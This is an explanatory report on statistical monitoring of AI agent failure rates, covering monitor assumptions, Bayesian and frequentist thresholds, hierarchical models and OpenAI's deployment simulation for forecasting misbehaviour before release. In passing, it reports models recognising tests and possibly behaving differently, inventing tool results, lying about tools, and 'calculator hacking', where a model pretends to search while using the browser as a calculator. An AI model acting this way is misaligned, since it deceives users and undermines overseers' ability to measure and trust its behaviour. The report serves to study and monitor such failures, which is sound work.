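The monitor worked correctly when Han and Qu gave it synthetic errors that were exchangeable, raising an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Observations are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, as with independent draws from one distribution. The errors from the real streams were not exchangeable, partly because each forecast covered 96 time steps and the next one began a single step later. Two successive forecasts therefore shared 95 of their 96 outcomes and tended to be wrong together. The filter also kept changing in response to its own errors.

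"Clean" in this test meant only that nobody had tampered with the data, so some alarms may have reflected real changes in the weather or traffic. The researchers therefore ran the complete system on artificial data that never drifted. It raised alarms in all 60 runs, so the system could violate the assumption without any outside change. They didn't establish which part of the system was responsible. E-detectors also failed, raising alarms in all 135 runs even at a threshold of 100,000.

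On the weather stream, the alarms also repeatedly triggered a response that made one brief disturbance much worse. One model's total error rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1, and the other two models' errors grew uncontrollably.

The 135 runs used one configuration and only five streams, all of them forecasts rather than incident records. They show that the guarantee can fail completely, but not how often it would fail for counts of agent failures. Those counts don't overlap as the forecasts did, but they can still violate the assumptions if failures cluster or follow weekly or seasonal patterns, or if the operator changes the agents after each alarm.

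*CURA* (2026) sets alarm thresholds for agents that operate computers, deciding once per task whether to raise an alarm instead of using a weekly count. A threshold designed to flag 10 percent of successful tasks caught 61 percent of failures in tasks that used several applications, but only 22 percent in browser tasks. When conditions changed, the false-alarm rate tripled. At the agent service, even the intended 10 percent rate would mean about 20,000 false alarms a week.

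Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor as the operator will deploy it, on data where nothing has changed, and publishing the raw number of alarms along with the guarantee. The operator of the agent service could replay its 25 baseline weeks through the monitor, first in their original order and then many times in random order. If the monitor raised an alarm on the original record but seldom on the shuffled ones, either the failures depend on one another over time or the baseline contains a change the operator missed.

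## How do Bayesian thresholds work, and how do they compare with frequentist ones?

A Bayesian threshold is a limit on a probability, such as the probability that the failure rate is above the ceiling. The operator calculates that probability by updating a prior with the record. A frequentist threshold instead limits how often a service with a given failure rate would lead the operator to the wrong decision. The two approaches nearly agree about the agent service's 100 ordinary failures, but for its 5 severe failures, the Bayesian answer depends noticeably on the prior.

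### Updating the failure rate

Statisticians usually combine Poisson counts with a gamma prior, because the update then needs only addition. If λ is the mean number of failures a week, a gamma prior with parameters a and b gives each value of λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

The Poisson probability of S failures in n weeks is proportional to λ^S × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

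λ^(a + S − 1) × e^(−(b + n)λ)

The posterior is also a gamma distribution, with parameters a + S and b + n, so its mean is (a + S)/(b + n). The prior therefore has the same effect as adding an earlier record of a failures in b weeks to the real one.

A flat prior, which gives every rate the same weight, has a = 1 and b = 0. Adding the baseline of 100 ordinary failures in 25 weeks gives a posterior with a = 101 and b = 25. Its mean is 4.04 failures a week. Under this posterior, the rate has a 95 percent probability of being between 3.3 and 4.9, which is almost exactly the frequentist interval for the same record.

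### Predicting next week's count

To predict next week's count, the operator averages the Poisson distribution over the posterior. This allows for uncertainty about λ as well as for chance, and the result is a negative binomial distribution. If A = a + S and N = b + n, the probability of x failures next week is

P(x) = (A + x − 1)! / (x! × (A − 1)!) × (N/(N + 1))^A × (1/(N + 1))^x

The mean is A/N and the variance is (A/N) × (1 + 1/N), which matches the formula for Poisson data in *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (Mitchell, Abdel-Salam and Mays, 2020). The overdispersed service described earlier also had negative binomial counts, but its rate changed from week to week. Here the rate is constant and the extra variance comes from the operator's uncertainty about the rate, so the extra variance shrinks as the baseline grows.

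The next table compares baselines of 5 and 25 weeks, both averaging 4 failures a week, under a flat prior. The operator wants the chance of a false alarm next week to be at most 1 in 350.

| What the operator knows | Variance of next week's count | Chance of 11 or more failures | Operator acts at | Average time to detect a doubling from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is exactly 4 | 4.0 | 0.28 percent | 11 | 5.4 weeks |
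| 100 failures in 25 weeks | 4.2 | 0.38 percent | 12 | 8.9 weeks |
| 20 failures in 5 weeks | 5.0 | 0.89 percent | 13 | 16 weeks |

With only five baseline weeks, an operator that acted at 11 would have three times the false-alarm probability it expected. The predictive limit corrects this but makes the chart slower to detect a real increase in failures.

The correction is right only on average over the plausible rates. If the five weeks happened to have few failures and the true mean was 6 a week, acting at 13 would still give a false alarm about every 113 weeks. The guaranteed-performance limits described earlier allow for such an unfavourable baseline.

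A frequentist can reach the same predictive limits without a prior. If the rate hasn't changed, each failure in the five baseline weeks and the new one has a 1 in 6 chance of falling in the new week. The binomial probability that at least 13 of 33 failures fall there is 0.16 percent, which is exactly the Bayesian probability of 13 or more failures in the new week under a flat prior.

### Limiting the probability of exceeding the ceiling

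A posterior for the failure rate can directly address whether the rate is acceptable, which neither a control limit nor a predictive limit can show. The operator chooses a ceiling for the rate and acts when the probability that the rate exceeds it passes a chosen level, such as 50 percent.

The invented series used earlier for the e-process had 34 failures in five weeks, or 6.8 a week. The ceiling for ordinary failures is 6 a week, or 30 expected over five weeks. With a flat prior and only those five weeks of data, the probability that the rate exceeds the ceiling is about 80 percent. In a frequentist test of whether the rate is at most 6, the same data are no real evidence that the rate is higher, because a service exactly at the ceiling would have 34 or more failures 26 percent of the time.

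An operator that acts at 50 percent would therefore act on this record, while one that requires significance at the 5 percent level would not. Most of the disagreement comes from the cutoffs, since a Bayesian who acts only at 95 percent would also wait. The 50 percent rule treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, whereas an operator using the significance test assumes the service is acceptable until the record strongly suggests otherwise.

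### Both methods on the 5 severe failures

The ceiling for severe failures is 2 per million tasks, or 0.4 a week. The earlier comparison of the two methods on the 5 severe failures used a flat prior. The next table adds Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, and also covers slightly better and slightly worse records.

| Severe failures in 25 weeks | Frequentist p-value for a rate of 2 per million | Probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million, flat prior | Same probability, Jeffreys' prior |
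|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| 7 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.172 |

The p-value is the chance of a record at least this good if the true rate is 2 per million. It equals the posterior probability, under a flat prior, that the rate is above that ceiling, because both come from the same gamma distribution. At the ceiling, which is 0.4 failures a week, having 5 or fewer failures in 25 weeks means that the sixth takes more than 25 weeks to arrive. The waiting time for the sixth failure has a gamma distribution with shape parameter 6. The flat prior adds 1 to the 5 recorded failures, so the posterior has the same shape parameter, and the probability that the rate is above the ceiling equals the probability that the wait is longer than 25 weeks.

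Jeffreys' prior has a = ½ and b = 0. Unlike a flat prior, it leads to the same conclusions whether the operator measures failures per task or tasks per failure. It adds half a failure to the record, while the flat prior adds a whole one, so it gives a more favourable result. The probability of exactly 5 failures is 0.038, and the p-value includes all of it. Counting only half would reduce the p-value to 0.048, close to the Jeffreys result.

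Unlike the p-value, the posterior gives the probability that this service's failure rate exceeds the ceiling, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

With a 5 percent cutoff, the operator could claim a failure rate below 2 per million under Jeffreys' prior but not under the flat prior. The two priors differ by half an imaginary failure, and a claim that depends on such a small difference is too weak to act on. The operator would do better to report both results and collect more data.

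### The dispute over priors

Flat and Jeffreys' priors contain very little information. A prior based on other services can change the answer much more.

| Prior | Equivalent earlier record | Posterior mean per million tasks | Probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a safer service | 2 failures in 20 weeks | 0.8 | 0.1 percent |
| Jeffreys' | half a failure in no time | 1.1 | 4.5 percent |
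| Flat | 1 failure in no time | 1.2 | 6.7 percent |
| Based on a worse service | 8 failures in 10 weeks | 1.9 | 36 percent |

Frequentists object that two operators with identical records can reach opposite conclusions if they use different priors, and that a company has an incentive to choose a favourable one. A Bayesian can reply that the prior is at least written down, so a regulator can replace it and repeat the calculation. Frequentist results also depend on choices, such as the cutoff and which weeks count as normal.

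The argument for using outside knowledge is strongest when data are scarce. Erto and colleagues say that with extremely small samples, classical estimates often contradict elementary engineering knowledge. They also warn that a prior must be wide enough. No amount of data can make the posterior include values to which the prior gives zero probability. For example, an operator whose prior excluded severe failure rates above 5 per million could never learn that its rate was 10 per million.

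A flat prior isn't neutral either. It gives the range from 1,001 to 1,002 failures per million as much weight as the range from 1 to 2, although no sensible operator would consider them equally likely. Here it is the cautious choice because it favours high rates.

The prior matters less with more data. For the 100 ordinary failures, replacing the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior lowers the posterior mean only from 4.04 to 4.02 failures a week.

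### Error guarantees and repeated checks

In repeated use, an exact 95 percent frequentist upper bound on the failure rate falls below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the true rate is. Bayesian bounds don't generally have this guarantee.

By the rule of three, a service with no severe failures must complete 1.5 million tasks to support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that its severe failure rate is below 2 per million. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives the same number, but with Jeffreys' prior the posterior probability that the rate is below 2 per million reaches 95 percent after only 960,000 tasks. A service whose true rate is exactly 2 per million has a 15 percent chance of completing that many tasks without a severe failure, so an operator using Jeffreys' prior would wrongly accept it three times as often as the 5 percent a frequentist would allow.

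A Bayesian would answer that few services have a rate of exactly 2 per million. If the prior correctly describes the services the operator meets, at least 95 percent of the ones the operator accepts have rates below that. The frequentist guarantee covers the worst case, whereas the Bayesian statement is about the average case and fails if the prior is wrong.

Bayesian and frequentist thresholds also differ on repeated checks. A posterior depends only on the prior and the record, not on when the operator planned to stop. Many Bayesians consider this a great advantage, since they think 5 failures in 25 weeks should mean the same thing whether or not the operator looked at them every Monday.

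However, checking repeatedly changes how often a posterior rule makes mistakes. Suppose the operator uses a flat prior and accepts a service as soon as the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 2 per million reaches 95 percent. A service whose true rate is exactly 2 per million has a 3 percent chance of passing if the operator checks only after 25 weeks, but an 11 percent chance if the operator checks every week.

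Polson and colleagues explain what Bayesian tests can guarantee. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the record, after averaging each over its prior. If the null hypothesis is a single rate, such as exactly 2 per million, the Bayes factor is an e-process, so the operator can check it as often as it likes. If the null hypothesis covers many rates, the guarantee applies to their prior-weighted average, but not necessarily to each rate. An operator that wants a guarantee for every rate at or above the ceiling needs a test designed to provide it.

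### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have a failure-free record and some reason to trust the design, but too little knowledge to specify a complete prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) traces a method for this situation, conservative Bayesian inference, to Bishop and colleagues in 2011 and to Strigini and Povyakalo in 2013. Assessors state only what they can justify, for example that they are 90 percent confident that a failure probability is below 0.001. The method finds the least favourable result among all priors consistent with that statement.

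Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. They assumed that engineers aimed for a death rate ε, one hundredth of the human rate p, and had a prior confidence θ that the car met this goal. For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at p, just too high to satisfy the claim. After n miles, the odds in favour of the claim are

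θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

For 95 percent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. This takes 69 million miles if θ is 90 percent and 476 million if θ is 10 percent. In the RAND study, the same claim required 275 million miles without deaths, and a flat prior gives nearly the same figure.

The formula also works for a new agent service that hasn't yet had a severe failure. With a goal of 0.2 per million and a ceiling of 2 per million, an operator who is 90 percent confident that the service meets the goal would need about 420,000 clean tasks, while one who is 10 percent confident would need 2.9 million. The smaller number is justified only if the 90 percent is, and that confidence has to come from evidence such as tests of a separate safety mechanism. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the record.

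Even a single failure makes the conservative method much more demanding. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, claiming a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles would require 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior but 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even at 90 percent prior confidence. After 43 deaths, claiming a rate below 8.72 per billion would require 6.4 billion miles with the flat prior and 79 billion with the conservative method.

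This happens because the assessor must also state a lowest possible failure rate. Once failures have occurred, the worst prior has its favourable part at that floor, where the observed failures are very improbable. Suppose the agent service's operator was 90 percent confident beforehand that the severe failure rate was at most 1 per million. After the 5 severe failures, conservative confidence in a rate below 2 per million would be 94 percent with a floor of 0.5 per million, but only 4 percent with a floor of 0.1 per million. A flat prior gives 93 percent. Few operators could justify one floor over the other, so the method is better suited to records with no failures.

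According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. An operator with a very pessimistic result can therefore look for more defensible facts about the service to specify more of the prior.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different quantity. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a claim differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. An operator who uses one in place of the other will get a result that is too optimistic while believing it is cautious.

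### Borrowing evidence from related records

Bayesian methods can also combine evidence from records that are related but not identical. Suppose the agent service's 5 million baseline tasks are split evenly among five kinds of work, which had 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 severe failures. Treating each kind separately leaves very few failures from which to estimate its rate, but combining them assumes that all five have the same rate.

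A hierarchical model takes a middle course by assuming that the five rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. The counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5. Chance alone would give a variance of 1, so the model attributes the other 0.5 to real differences between the rates. A gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 has a = 2 and b = 2, so the shared prior has the same weight as data showing 2 failures in 2 million tasks.

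| Severe failures in a million tasks | Estimated rate per million with the shared prior | Probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million, flat prior | Same probability, shared prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 14 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 | 1.00 | 41 percent | 6 percent |
| 3 | 1.67 | 86 percent | 29 percent |

With separate flat priors, an operator that acts at a 50 percent probability would act on the kind of work with three failures. With the shared prior it would not, because the other kinds of work suggest that such a high rate is unusual. The shared prior prevents many false alarms when an operator monitors dozens of kinds of work. But if one kind really is different, for example because only its agents can make payments, the shared prior pulls its estimated failure rate down towards the average and weakens a correct warning. Five counts are also too few to estimate the common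 distribution well, so a full hierarchical analysis would give wider intervals than this shortcut.

Researchers have begun to use such models for language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, pool related tasks, such as coding in Python and in C++, but treat coding and law as independent. They weight each kind of task by how often users request it, and estimate the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. They use a set of priors rather than a single one, and report the range of results.

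Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare their method with two others. Miller's frequentist approach widens the margin of error when test questions are related, but doesn't pool estimates. HiBayES, another hierarchical Bayesian method, pools them but uses priors that contain almost no outside information. Their own method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. They say that agents with memory or tools violate this assumption and need a different model, so the method doesn't directly suit a service whose agents leave files or messages for one another.

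Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) nevertheless used it in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a study of multi-agent systems. Three models read web pages about chemicals and listed the official hazard statements. On chemicals with a single statement, none of the models made a mistake in 18 to 20 runs each. On chemicals with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70.

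None of the three models failed on the single-statement chemicals, but their estimates for that category differed because the method pools it with the other category. The highest estimated failure probability was 7.6 percent for GPT-5-mini, 11.5 percent for Gemini and 13.7 percent for Qwen. Pooling is reasonable if both categories need the same skills, but a reader who saw only these figures could easily think that Qwen had failed on the easy chemicals.

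Pooling doesn't correct for dependence within the data. The study submitted only nine chemicals to every model, about ten times each, but the calculation treated every run as independent. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once, the range for GPT-5-mini's overall failure probability widened from 0.05–3.6 percent to 0.4–33.5 percent. An operator that tests an agent many times on the same few tasks will have the same problem.

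### The probability that a service is normal now

All the Bayesian calculations so far assume a constant rate, so old data can delay detection of a change. If the agent service's failure rate doubled to 8 per week after the 25-week baseline, a posterior based on every week would take about another 25 weeks to reach a 50 percent probability that the rate exceeds the ceiling of 6.

Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, avoids this by calculating the probability that a process is currently in control. The method allows for a process that goes wrong, recovers and goes wrong again, as can happen when an operator repairs a service without shutting it down. The baseline stays fixed, so new data can't gradually change what counts as normal.

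A simplified version for the agent service has two states, a normal one with 4 failures a week and a bad one with 8. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each week of switching from either state to the other. Every week, the operator

1. adjusts the previous week's probabilities for a possible switch
2. multiplies each by the Poisson probability of the new count in that state
3. divides both results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

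The first five counts below are those from the e-process example, and the last two are a possible recovery.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability that the service is normal | 98% | 83% | 94% | 55% | 34% | 65% | 92% |

An operator with a limit of 50 percent would act in week 5, the same week as with the e-process, and would have evidence of recovery from week 6 onward. An ordinary e-process cannot provide evidence of recovery, because it measures only the evidence against the hypothesis.

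Ross's full method doesn't require the bad rate to be known in advance. It uses a prior for the rate in each bad period and tracks when the current period may have begun. In one illustration, inspectors check batches of 500 items, and the normal defect rate is 1 percent. With a limit of 50 percent, the chart signalled 11 batches after the rate rose to 1.5 percent and took 15 batches to detect the recovery. It signalled 3 batches after a later rise to 2 percent.

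### Calibrating the limit by simulation

Ross stresses that a posterior probability describes the current state of the process, while the false-alarm rate depends on the whole procedure. A 50 percent limit on the posterior probability therefore doesn't imply a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, or any other particular rate. Comparing the consequences of a false alarm and a missed change can suggest a limit for a single decision, but not the best one for monitoring that continues for months.

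Ross therefore chose the limit by simulation. The data were the times between failures, with 50 baseline observations. In each repetition, Ross drew a plausible normal failure rate from the posterior, simulated 200 observations at that rate and recorded when the chart would have signalled. Over 1,000 repetitions, a limit of 0.485 gave an average of 0.99 false signals per 200 observations, close to the target of 1. This gives a Bayesian chart the kind of false-alarm rate a frequentist would want, although the rate is averaged over the uncertainty about the normal failure rate.

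The next table compares the chart with an established frequentist one over 1,000 simulated sequences. The failure rate rose to four times its normal value, and in the case with a recovery it later rose to five times the normal value. Delays are counted in observations and exclude missed changes.

| | Bayesian chart | Frequentist chart |
|---|---|---|
| Single change: average delay | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Single change: missed | none | 1.4 percent |
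| Single change: false signals per sequence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| With recovery: delay for the first rise | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| With recovery: delay in recognising recovery | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| With recovery: delay for the second rise | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| With recovery: false signals per sequence | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The Bayesian chart was faster throughout, but the comparison was tilted in its favour. Its prior for bad periods had a mean of four times the normal rate, the same size as the first rise, while the frequentist chart's design did not use this information. The two charts were also designed for slightly different false-alarm targets, and the Bayesian chart gave more false signals in the case with a recovery.

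The practical difference depends on how often failures occur. At four times the normal rate, the agent service would have 16 ordinary failures a week, so the Bayesian chart would signal less than a day earlier. For severe failures, it would signal about two weeks earlier, if the baseline were good enough.

### When the prior or the baseline is poor

Ross also tested the chart with less favorable priors. When the prior for bad periods had a mean of twice the normal rate instead of four times, the average delay in detecting the first rise grew from 6.6 to 9.7 observations, which was slower than the frequentist chart. A vague prior for the normal rate did little harm with 50 baseline observations, giving a delay of 6.8.

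With the same vague prior but only five baseline observations, the calibration set the limit at 0.005, the lowest value tested, and still didn't reach the intended false-alarm rate. The chart missed 19 percent of the first rises and took about 17 observations to detect the rest. It missed 11 percent of the second rises and took about 15 observations to detect the others. The agent service's baseline also has five severe failures, so an operator shouldn't expect a vague prior to make up for the lack of data.

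A more informative prior for the normal rate, centred 50 percent too high, reduced the missed first rises to 0.4 percent with five observations. The average delay was still 17.

Changes in an unexpected direction caused the most misses. When Ross kept the prior for bad periods centred on a fourfold rise but halved the failure rate, the chart missed 77 percent of the first changes and 44 percent of the second. An operator may not mind missing an improvement, but a sudden fall in recorded failures can also mean that a detector has stopped working. An operator who wants to notice falls as well as rises needs a prior that includes both lower and higher rates.

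The chart performed better when just a tenth of the baseline observations came from the bad state, with the delay rising only to 7.2. When the rate climbed gradually over 50 observations instead of jumping, the chart signalled after an average of 23 observations, by which time the rate had more than doubled.

### Tracking a drifting rate against a ceiling

For rates that drift, Ross replaces the two states with an acceptable range, such as all defect rates up to 2 percent. The operator specifies how quickly the rate might drift, updates the rate's probability distribution after each batch, and acts when the probability that the rate is within the range falls below a limit.

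The posterior for this model has no simple formula, so Ross uses a particle filter. It keeps thousands of possible values of the current rate, moves each one slightly at random, and gives more weight to those that better explain the new data. The share of the total weight inside the acceptable range estimates the probability that the current rate is acceptable.

In a simulation, the defect rate rose from 1 to 4 percent over 60 batches of 500 items and later fell. The results depended heavily on the limit.

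| The operator acts when the probability of an acceptable rate falls below | Average delay after the rate passes 2 percent | Average number of signals before it passes 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5 percent | 0.03 batches | 1.59 |
| 50 percent | 2.9 batches | 0.26 |
| 10 percent | 9.0 batches | 0.006 |

The 98.5 percent limit was chosen by simulation to give about one false signal per 200 normal batches. It detected the crossing almost immediately, mainly because it had often already signalled while the rate was rising but still acceptable. An operator might welcome the early warning, but it doesn't prove that the rate has passed the ceiling. The same limit was slow to detect recovery, taking 12 batches on average and missing it in 5 percent of runs.

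Ross also applied the method to 11 chemical measurements of white wine. In sequences where better wine was followed by 50 observations of slightly worse wine, the chart took 17 observations on average to signal the switch and missed 3 percent of switches. Ross built the sequences by random sampling because the wines had no natural time order, so the test shows only that the method can handle many measurements at once.

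### Are Bayesian charts always economically optimal?

Some researchers have claimed that Bayesian control charts are economically optimal, meaning that no other chart has a lower long-run cost. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Remarks on Bayesian Control Charts*, trace this claim to a 1952 result by Girshick and Rubin, who showed that if every item a machine produces is inspected at no cost, the best policy is to stop and repair the machine when the posterior probability that it is in the bad state exceeds a fixed limit.

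Girshick and Rubin also proposed a rule for machines whose output is only partly inspected. In 1965, Taylor showed with a counterexample that this rule was not optimal. Yet Calabrese in 1995 and Makis in 2008 and 2009 cited Taylor's work as showing that non-Bayesian methods are not optimal. Makis also described a Bayesian limit as proven optimal under standard assumptions. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found no such general proof in the papers that Calabrese and Makis cited.

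Two specialists in Bayesian charts replied that the result is well known from the theory of decisions under partial information, in which the posterior contains all the information in the record needed to make the best decision. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi answered that neither specialist had given a proof or found an error in Taylor's counterexample.

Both sides can be partly right, because the best decision may depend on the record only through the posterior probability even if no single fixed limit on that probability determines it. An operator that inspects only part of its output must also decide when to inspect more, and the best choice among waiting, inspecting and repairing may not switch at one fixed probability. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi's short note relies on Taylor's counterexample without working through it, but one valid counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

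The 1952 proof doesn't apply to most AI operators, because they check only a sample of their agents' work. They can still use a Bayesian chart, but they need to compare it with the alternatives in simulations of their own service.

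## How can limits be set for a new model with no record?

Developers often replace a model before it has a useful baseline. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The data on GPT-5.1 run from November 12 to December 9, 2025, and the data on its successor begin two days later. An operator that switched to each new model at release would have had about four weeks with GPT-5.1, but the agent service's baseline took 25 weeks.

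Until a new model has its own record, the operator can draw on

- the predecessor's record, which is long but describes a different model
- pre-release tests, which describe the new model but seldom its ordinary use
- simulated use, in which the new model answers requests that people made to the old one
- a staged rollout, in which the new model first handles a small share of real tasks.

Each of these gives an expected failure rate. To turn that rate into a limit, the operator also needs to know how far off the estimate is likely to be.

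Ordinary pre-release tests are a poor guide to failure rates in deployment because developers tend to choose prompts that are difficult or have caused failures before. Models can also often recognise a test and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 99 to 100 percent of conventional test records as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

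### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Other models grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new kinds.
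4. The share of replies with each misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same graders measure the real rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misalignment, such as inventing the results of a tool. With GPT-5.4, the actual rates of these behaviours ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The agent service's ordinary failure rate, 2 per 100,000 tasks, would be among the lowest of these.

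The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing the results, the team also corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures.

### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had a median error of a factor of 1.5 over three releases. For a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

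Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used the predecessor's rates as the estimate for the new model. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, and converted the test results into rates using the records of three earlier models. The next table is calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates.

| Forecast | Behaviours covered | Median error | Errors above a factor of 2 | Largest error |
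|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 20 | 1.5 | 5 | 21 |
| Predecessor's rate | 20 | 1.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Challenging Prompts | 9 | 1.9 | 4 | more than 30 |

For a typical behaviour, the predecessor's rate predicted the new model's rate as well as the simulation did, and a statistical test found no overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. An operator can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much, but the simulation can help because it correctly predicted the direction of these larger changes 84 percent of the time.

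All nine forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were off by more than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. They found from the differences that most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers say they have fixed a suspected fault, but operators should plan for errors of the size already seen until another release confirms the improvement.

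### Rates too low to simulate

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages (0.5 per 100,000). Even slightly above that rate, the counts are tiny. The forecast for extremist content, 1.3 per 100,000, was based on two or three replies in about 200,000, and the real rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find, because no grader exists for them. The researchers assumed that their audit of 700,000 real conversations would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 29 per million would have a 99.5 percent chance of occurring that often. That rate is higher than the agent service's total rate of ordinary failures. Its severe failures, at 1 per million, are far too rare for such an audit to notice.

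The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. A retrospective audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found calculator hacking before that model's release, but this is only weak evidence of what an audit would catch, because calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI also tested WildChat, a public collection of about 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had free access to older models and agreed to publication. The researchers replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better on a given behaviour were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

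Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in a companion post on five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising because two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. WildChat can therefore give an outside auditor a rough idea of chat failures, but it would be a bad basis for setting an agent service's limits.

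### Forecasting from the worst queries

A small test may contain no failures at all and still hold information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the elicitation probability, which is the chance p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour if the model answers it once. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

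1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high values of p, so the researchers forecast how the highest values grow with the number of queries. They convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the share S of queries above ψ often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

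ln S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a service with n queries, about one query will be in the top 1/n, so they set S = 1/n and solve for its score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back gives the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p for the worst query falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase lowers −ln p by a third of its remaining value. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is then 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries and 1.7 percent among 100,000.

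The main test used queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used the scores from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time.

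These results can distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but they are too coarse for a control limit because the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers never checked a forecast for a service more than about a thousand times larger than its test.

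Estimating p takes many sampled replies when p is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, then weight each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 replies are harmful and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many replies for the same accuracy.

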